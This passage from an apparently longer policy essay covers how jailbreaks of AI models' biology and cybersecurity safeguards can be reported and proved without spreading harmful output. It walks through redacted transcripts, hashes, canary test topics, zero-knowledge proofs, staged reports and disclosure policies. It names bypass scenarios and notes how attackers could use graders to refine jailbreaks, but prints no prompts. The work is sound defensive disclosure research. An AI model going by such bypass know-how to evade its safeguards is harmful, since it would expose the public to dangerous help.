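The pull request was harmless, but the researchers had to break into an employee's account to open it. OpenAI later said that its bounty excludes testing against the forum where the attack began, and that it had paid only for the flaw on its own side. Someone who copied the method could therefore still face legal risk.

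Some organizations ask for harmless proof from the start. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre tells people who report flaws in its own websites that their steps for reproducing a problem should be benign and non-destructive. This is harder to arrange for a jailbreak. A person can show that a website is open to intruders without taking anything from it, but people usually prove that a model gives dangerous help by showing the help it gave.

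### Six methods compared

| Method | Highest level of proof | What it still reveals | Whom people must trust | Status for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted transcript | Shown | That the model helps with a certain topic | The reporter, about the hidden text | In use, informally |
| Conversation identifier | Repeatable, if staff rerun the conversation | Nothing new outside the company | The developer, to read its logs and describe them honestly | Optional field in FLARE-AI |
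| Fixed question set on the developer's platform | General | Which questions worry the developer | The developer, to grade fairly | In use in bounties |
| Harmless test topic | Repeatable, for the bypass only | The jailbreak, if someone leaks it | The developer, to guard the test topic like a real one | Proposal |
| Staged report | Any, because staff do the later tests | Only what each stage requires | Both sides | Proposal, though some reporters do it unprompted |
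| Cryptographic proof | Repeatable | That an exploit exists | Whoever defined the failure | Proposal |

### Redacted transcripts and conversation identifiers

A redacted transcript keeps evidence that a safeguard failed, such as the topic and the model's willingness to help, but omits materials, quantities and steps. Barton-Cooper sent xAI screenshots redacted this way. The recipient can't tell whether the hidden text was correct, so a redacted transcript can't prove uplift. Untrained reporters may also hide an alarming name but leave in the step that matters most.

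A reporter can make a redacted transcript more convincing by adding a hash, a short code computed from the full document. Changing a single letter in the document produces a different hash, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the text. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used hashes for software flaws that Anthropic's model had found. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic published hashes for some of them and promised to release the full documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw.

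Someone reporting a jailbreak could send a hash of the full transcript along with the redacted version. If the developer later asked for the original, its staff could use the hash to check that the reporter hadn't altered it since sending the report. The hash wouldn't prove that the transcript was genuine, because a forged transcript can be hashed too. The reporter should also add random characters to the transcript before hashing it, or an attacker could test guesses about a short prompt until one matched the hash.

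A conversation identifier is better evidence that the transcript is genuine. The reporter sends a code or link, and the developer's staff use it to read the stored conversation. This is the best method for an ordinary user because the dangerous text stays on servers that already hold it and the reporter doesn't have to do any more testing. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted something better than a box for typing in a code, such as a link the product generates automatically.

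The method fails if the developer has deleted the log, or if the model ran on the reporter's own computer. It may also fail if the reporter used another company's product, because the conversation may be in that company's records instead. If the developer's staff reply that the log contains nothing dangerous, a reporter who kept no copy has no evidence to dispute them.

### Fixed question sets and harmless test topics

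OpenAI's biology bounty already uses a fixed set of questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a similar contest that tested new classifiers on a demo version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A platform like this could also grade each answer automatically and show the participant only a pass or a fail. Participants could then prove that a jailbreak was general without seeing weapons instructions, but they would have to trust the grader. An attacker posing as a participant could use the results to perfect a jailbreak, and the list of questions is mildly hazardous because it reveals what the developer's experts fear. Both risks are reasons to vet participants, which makes the method a poor fit for someone who finds a failure by accident.

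The EICAR file is a harmless string of 68 characters that antivirus companies have agreed to detect as if it were a virus. Anyone can use it, without vetting, to check that a scanner is running. No AI developer appears to offer an equivalent for jailbreaks, but one could be fairly simple. The developer would pick a harmless subject, such as the recipe for an imaginary cake, train the model to refuse requests for it, and add it to the filter that blocks dangerous biology content. A reporter whose jailbreak produced the recipe could prove the bypass without producing dangerous material.

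The recipe could contain a secret phrase, so that nobody could fake the answer. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) proposes a related method for software bounties, in which the organizer plants a bug. The organizer can commit to the bug cryptographically before the search starts and later prove to participants that it existed. An AI developer could likewise publish a hash of the secret phrase in advance, so that it couldn't later deny that a reporter had extracted the right one.

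A jailbreak that gets a model to leak a protected cake recipe may not get past its biology safeguards. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 jailbreak prompts, and 50 of them get past the biology safeguards. Of those 50, 45 also extract the recipe, but so do 95 of the 950 that fail on biology. Only 45 of the 140 prompts that extract the recipe, or 32%, therefore work on biology. That rate is high enough to justify rerunning a reporter's prompt on a real biology question, but not to declare an emergency.

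Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many harmless cybersecurity requests as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. A reporter could prove a bypass of the same filter without producing an attack by showing that a jailbreak gets one of these requests answered. However, the safest requests to test are also the least like a real attack, so a technique that works on them may fail on more dangerous ones. The known and planted flaws in Amazon's report had the same weakness.

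### Cryptographic proof that an exploit exists

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing the evidence for it. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that produces such proofs for software flaws. Both sides start with the program's code. The tool converts it into a huge set of logical checks, which pass only if some input causes a specified error when the program runs as written, such as reading memory that it shouldn't. The person who found the flaw supplies the exploit as a secret input. The two sides' computers then exchange messages, and the recipient learns only that every check passed.

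The researchers used it to prove three known flaws in old versions of real programs. One was Heartbleed, which had let attackers read private data from servers running the encryption software OpenSSL. Ordinary security tools warn that a program may leak data, and they are sometimes wrong. Someone who can't see the exploit can't investigate such a warning, so Cuéllar and colleagues defined data leaks in a new way, with checks intended to pass only when a leak really happens.

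The time and storage a zero-knowledge proof requires depend on the program. DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) reports that a team led by the company Galois needed about eight minutes to convince another party of a flaw in a graphics tool. A second team, from Trail of Bits, proved that it could open a smart lock without revealing how. Recipients could verify that team's proofs in 23 to 256 seconds on a desktop computer, but the statements took up as much as 1.1 gigabytes.

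This method suits blockchains because anyone can run their software and get the same result. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) explains that a valid proof guarantees the exploit would work if someone replayed it on the live system.

Zero-knowledge proofs are much harder to produce for failures in commercial AI models. The reporter doesn't have the model's weights, so they can't run the calculation the proof must cover. That calculation is also enormous, and it uses decimal arithmetic that Cheesecloth's simulated processor can handle only indirectly. The same prompt may produce a different answer each time. The biggest problem is that nobody has a precise definition of a dangerous answer. A reporter could use a classifier's score instead, but that would prove only that the score was high. No zero-knowledge proof of a jailbreak in a commercial model appears to exist.

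Even a perfect proof that hides the prompt wouldn't help engineers fix the failure, because they would learn only that some prompt works. Such a proof would be most useful when a developer ignores reports, since the reporter could convince a regulator or journalist without handing over the jailbreak. A live demonstration would probably be easier. A trusted witness could choose a harmless question that the model is supposed to refuse, and the reporter could get the model to answer it while keeping the prompt hidden.

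### A biological report from first message to fix

In a staged report, the reporter sends a summary first and adds the exploit only when the developer asks for it and explains why. Suppose a graduate student finds a jailbreak that gets a model to give detailed help with a dangerous bacterium. The developer doesn't store conversations from the student's university account, so its staff can't look up the answer.

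| Day | What the student does | What the developer does | Level of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sends the model's version, the time, the general topic, the success rate (three of five tries) and a hash of the transcript | Sends an automatic receipt with a case number | Described |
| 1 | Stops testing | Has a named employee reply, promise not to suspend the account over these tests, and ask for the prompt because there is no log to rerun | Described |
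| 2 | Uploads the prompt, without the answers, to an encrypted page that two reviewers can open | Runs the prompt 200 times and gets past the safeguards 90 times | Repeatable |
| 3 | Nothing | Has a biologist read ten of the answers on its own system, and tries the technique on 20 private questions, of which 12 get answers | General |
| 4 | Nothing | Turns on a temporary filter that also blocks some harmless biology questions | General |
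| 12 | Sends two variants of the prompt held back until now | Replaces the filter, finds that one variant still works, and repairs that too by day 15 | General |
| 60 | Publishes an account of the failure and the repair, without the prompt | Deletes the answers and keeps the prompt in a restricted set for testing new models | General |

The student produces no dangerous text after the first message, and no copy of any answer leaves the student's computer or the developer's servers. The biologist's opinion helps the developer decide how urgently to act, but nobody runs an uplift trial, and the developer can add the temporary filter without one.

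Staff can check the repair by running the original prompt another 300 times. If none of the answers is dangerous, they can be 95% confident that the prompt now works less than about 1% of the time. The two variants test whether engineers stopped the technique or only one wording of it. The developer keeps the prompt afterward because an old failure can return in a new model, as Kuszmar says happened with Inception.

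The process is most likely to break down on day 1. If the student gets only the automatic receipt, the prompt should stay where it is, and the student needs a deadline after which to contact someone else. Developers have set such deadlines for companies they report to. When Anthropic finds a flaw in other people's software, it aims to publish the details after 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 days if it isn't, or as soon as a patch is out. If attackers are already using the flaw, it aims for seven days.

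### CERT/CC and the standard forms

The student could turn to CERT/CC, which is also useful when one jailbreak affects several companies. Before publishing its note on Inception and a second jailbreak, CERT/CC gave Anthropic and four other companies 50 days' notice, but Meta got 38 days and X only 17. Of the seven, only DeepSeek has a statement in the note. A coordinator can find the right contacts and set a deadline, but it can't make a company reply.

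A standard form would save reporters from writing a separate report for each company. The 2025 proposal by Longpre, Appel and their co-authors includes one. Bugcrowd, which supports the idea, wants the form to cover the system, the time, a description of the flaw and the steps for reproducing it. Those steps are the hazardous part, because a reporter who sends the same form to every company also sends each one the working prompt.

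FLARE-AI is a working version of this idea. Only six of its 17 to 30 fields are required, and they cover basic facts such as the system, the type of flaw, a description and the time. Reproduction steps, success rates and evidence files are optional, so people can submit a report at the lowest level of proof. The tool then suggests recipients, and the reporter can choose from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. Reporters can also download the finished report and send it themselves, in which case FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

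Sending one report to many recipients is efficient but could multiply copies of a jailbreak. FLARE-AI partly addresses this by giving developers the full technical details and incident databases only public information. Child-safety experts consulted by Longpre and colleagues suggested a stricter split for abuse images, in which the evidence goes to the proper authorities and a sanitized report goes to FLARE-AI. The same split would suit weapons reports, with the affected developer getting the prompt and everyone else learning only that a problem exists.

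Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and Longpre and colleagues leave its effects on reporting and triage to future research. They asked security researchers to use early versions of the form to report real flaws the researchers had already found, then fixed problems such as confusing terms and missing "unknown" options. This is good evidence about the form's wording, but the participants were experienced at reporting flaws.

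### The proposed clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks, modeled on CERT/CC. It would take reports all year, check reporters' identities and grade each jailbreak by a common standard. Outside specialists would judge the dangerous answers. The clearinghouse would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a limited time to fix the problem. Afterward it would help the reporter publish, pay a bounty from a fund that developers contribute to, and release figures on how quickly each model gets fixed.

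A clearinghouse would address the complaint that developers grade reports about their own models. It might not be fully independent, since developers would fund the bounties and help write the standard. It would also collect the most dangerous jailbreaks for every leading model in one place, making it a far more valuable target than an ordinary bounty platform. The clearinghouse could reduce this danger by testing prompts on the developers' own platforms and keeping only the results.

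Identity checks could deter people who want to report anonymously. A sensible compromise would be to accept a summary from anyone and check identities only before exchanging sensitive material.

Developers could adopt parts of the proposal now, without a new organization. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask them to limit their NDAs to full prompts and harmful answers, so that researchers can describe a failure in general terms after a fix or a reasonable wait. They also want exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers, and an independent expert to hear appeals against a developer's grading.

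Anthropic already has outside security companies review the software flaws Claude finds before notifying the maintainers (Anthropic, 2026). This shows that a developer is willing to let outsiders handle sensitive reports, at least about other people's products.

### UK guidance and Transluce's rules

On September 2, 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *From bugs to bypasses*, a collaboration with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It adapts the rules for disclosing software flaws into advice for developers that want to receive jailbreak reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two agencies recommend that developers set a clear scope and deal with the weaknesses they can find themselves before inviting outsiders. They also recommend making reports easy to track and reproduce, for example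 through unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing.

An identifier lets staff find a conversation without anyone emailing it. A tool for copying and sharing conversations could spread them further unless the developer controls who can open the link. The agencies left some hard questions open, including how to judge severity without knowing where a model is in use. In *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, Rowe also reports the agencies' warning that a developer without mature security practices may mishandle the reports it gets. Such a developer shouldn't start by asking for a jailbreak prompt it can't protect.

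AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires outside evaluators to publish a disclosure policy. Under the policy Transluce adopted in August 2026, universal jailbreaks count as security vulnerabilities, which Transluce generally reports to the developer first. It usually waits no more than 60 days before publishing, unless it agrees on a longer period with a developer that is making a real effort. It may leave out details that would help someone make a weapon, and may give the developer more detail than it publishes.

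Transluce may also withhold some attack prompts from the developer, so that it can test whether a fix works on prompts the engineers haven't seen. The student's two variants serve the same purpose. The withheld prompts stay dangerous until someone uses them in a test, so they need the same protection as the ones in the report.

Transluce may give no advance notice to developers that have retaliated against researchers or that offer no safe harbor. This gives companies a reason to treat researchers well. However, if Transluce published a serious jailbreak without notice, attackers would learn of it as early as the developer did, and the public would bear most of the risk.

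### False reports

If reporting is easier, more people will send mistaken or invented reports, and triage already takes a lot of work. But there are other ways to filter reports than requiring a working exploit, which doesn't always work well, as curl's maintainers found with Anthropic's scanner.

For chatbots, automated replay is probably the most promising alternative. When a report arrives, a program looks up the conversation, checks that the reported answer appeared in it, and reruns the last message many times. An automatic grader then estimates whether any of the new answers is dangerous. Invented transcripts fail at the first step, without taking up anyone's time.

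In the earlier example of 1,000 reports, requiring proof cut the cost of checking to $52,000 but lost 15 valid reports. Suppose replay costs $1 per report and removes 800 of the 950 invalid ones without losing any valid ones. Staff then check the remaining 200 at $400 each, for a total of $81,000 including replay. That is $29,000 more than requiring proof, or about $1,900 for each of the 15 valid reports kept. This estimate leaves out the cost of building the replay system, and a real system would miss some valid reports.

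Replaying a reported conversation won't show whether the reporter exaggerated the danger, because the conversation can be genuine and the answer harmless. A grader that can't judge chemistry will also pass some convincing but wrong answers on to staff. The developer should avoid automatically telling reporters whether a replay succeeded, since an attacker could submit prompts just to find out which ones work. If a replay doesn't reproduce a dangerous logged answer, a person should still read that answer, because the failure may be rare.

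A developer could make false reports costly by requiring a deposit of, say, $20 and refunding it if the report turned out to be sincere. Someone who sent 500 invented reports and got 2% of the deposits back would lose $9,800, while an honest reporter with a 90% chance of a refund would expect to lose $2. But the developer would decide who gets a refund. If it returned deposits only for proven failures, a sincere nurse with a 30% chance of proving the failure would expect to lose $14. It would be fairer to return the money whenever the conversation appears in the log. Deposits would still make anonymous reporting harder, and no AI developer appears to use them for jailbreak reports.

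Software bounty programs, such as those run by HackerOne's customers, already use reputation to filter reports. But someone reporting a dangerous answer for the first time has no record, so a developer that relied on reputation alone would put them last. A developer could replay a weapons transcript within minutes of receiving it, regardless of who sent it.
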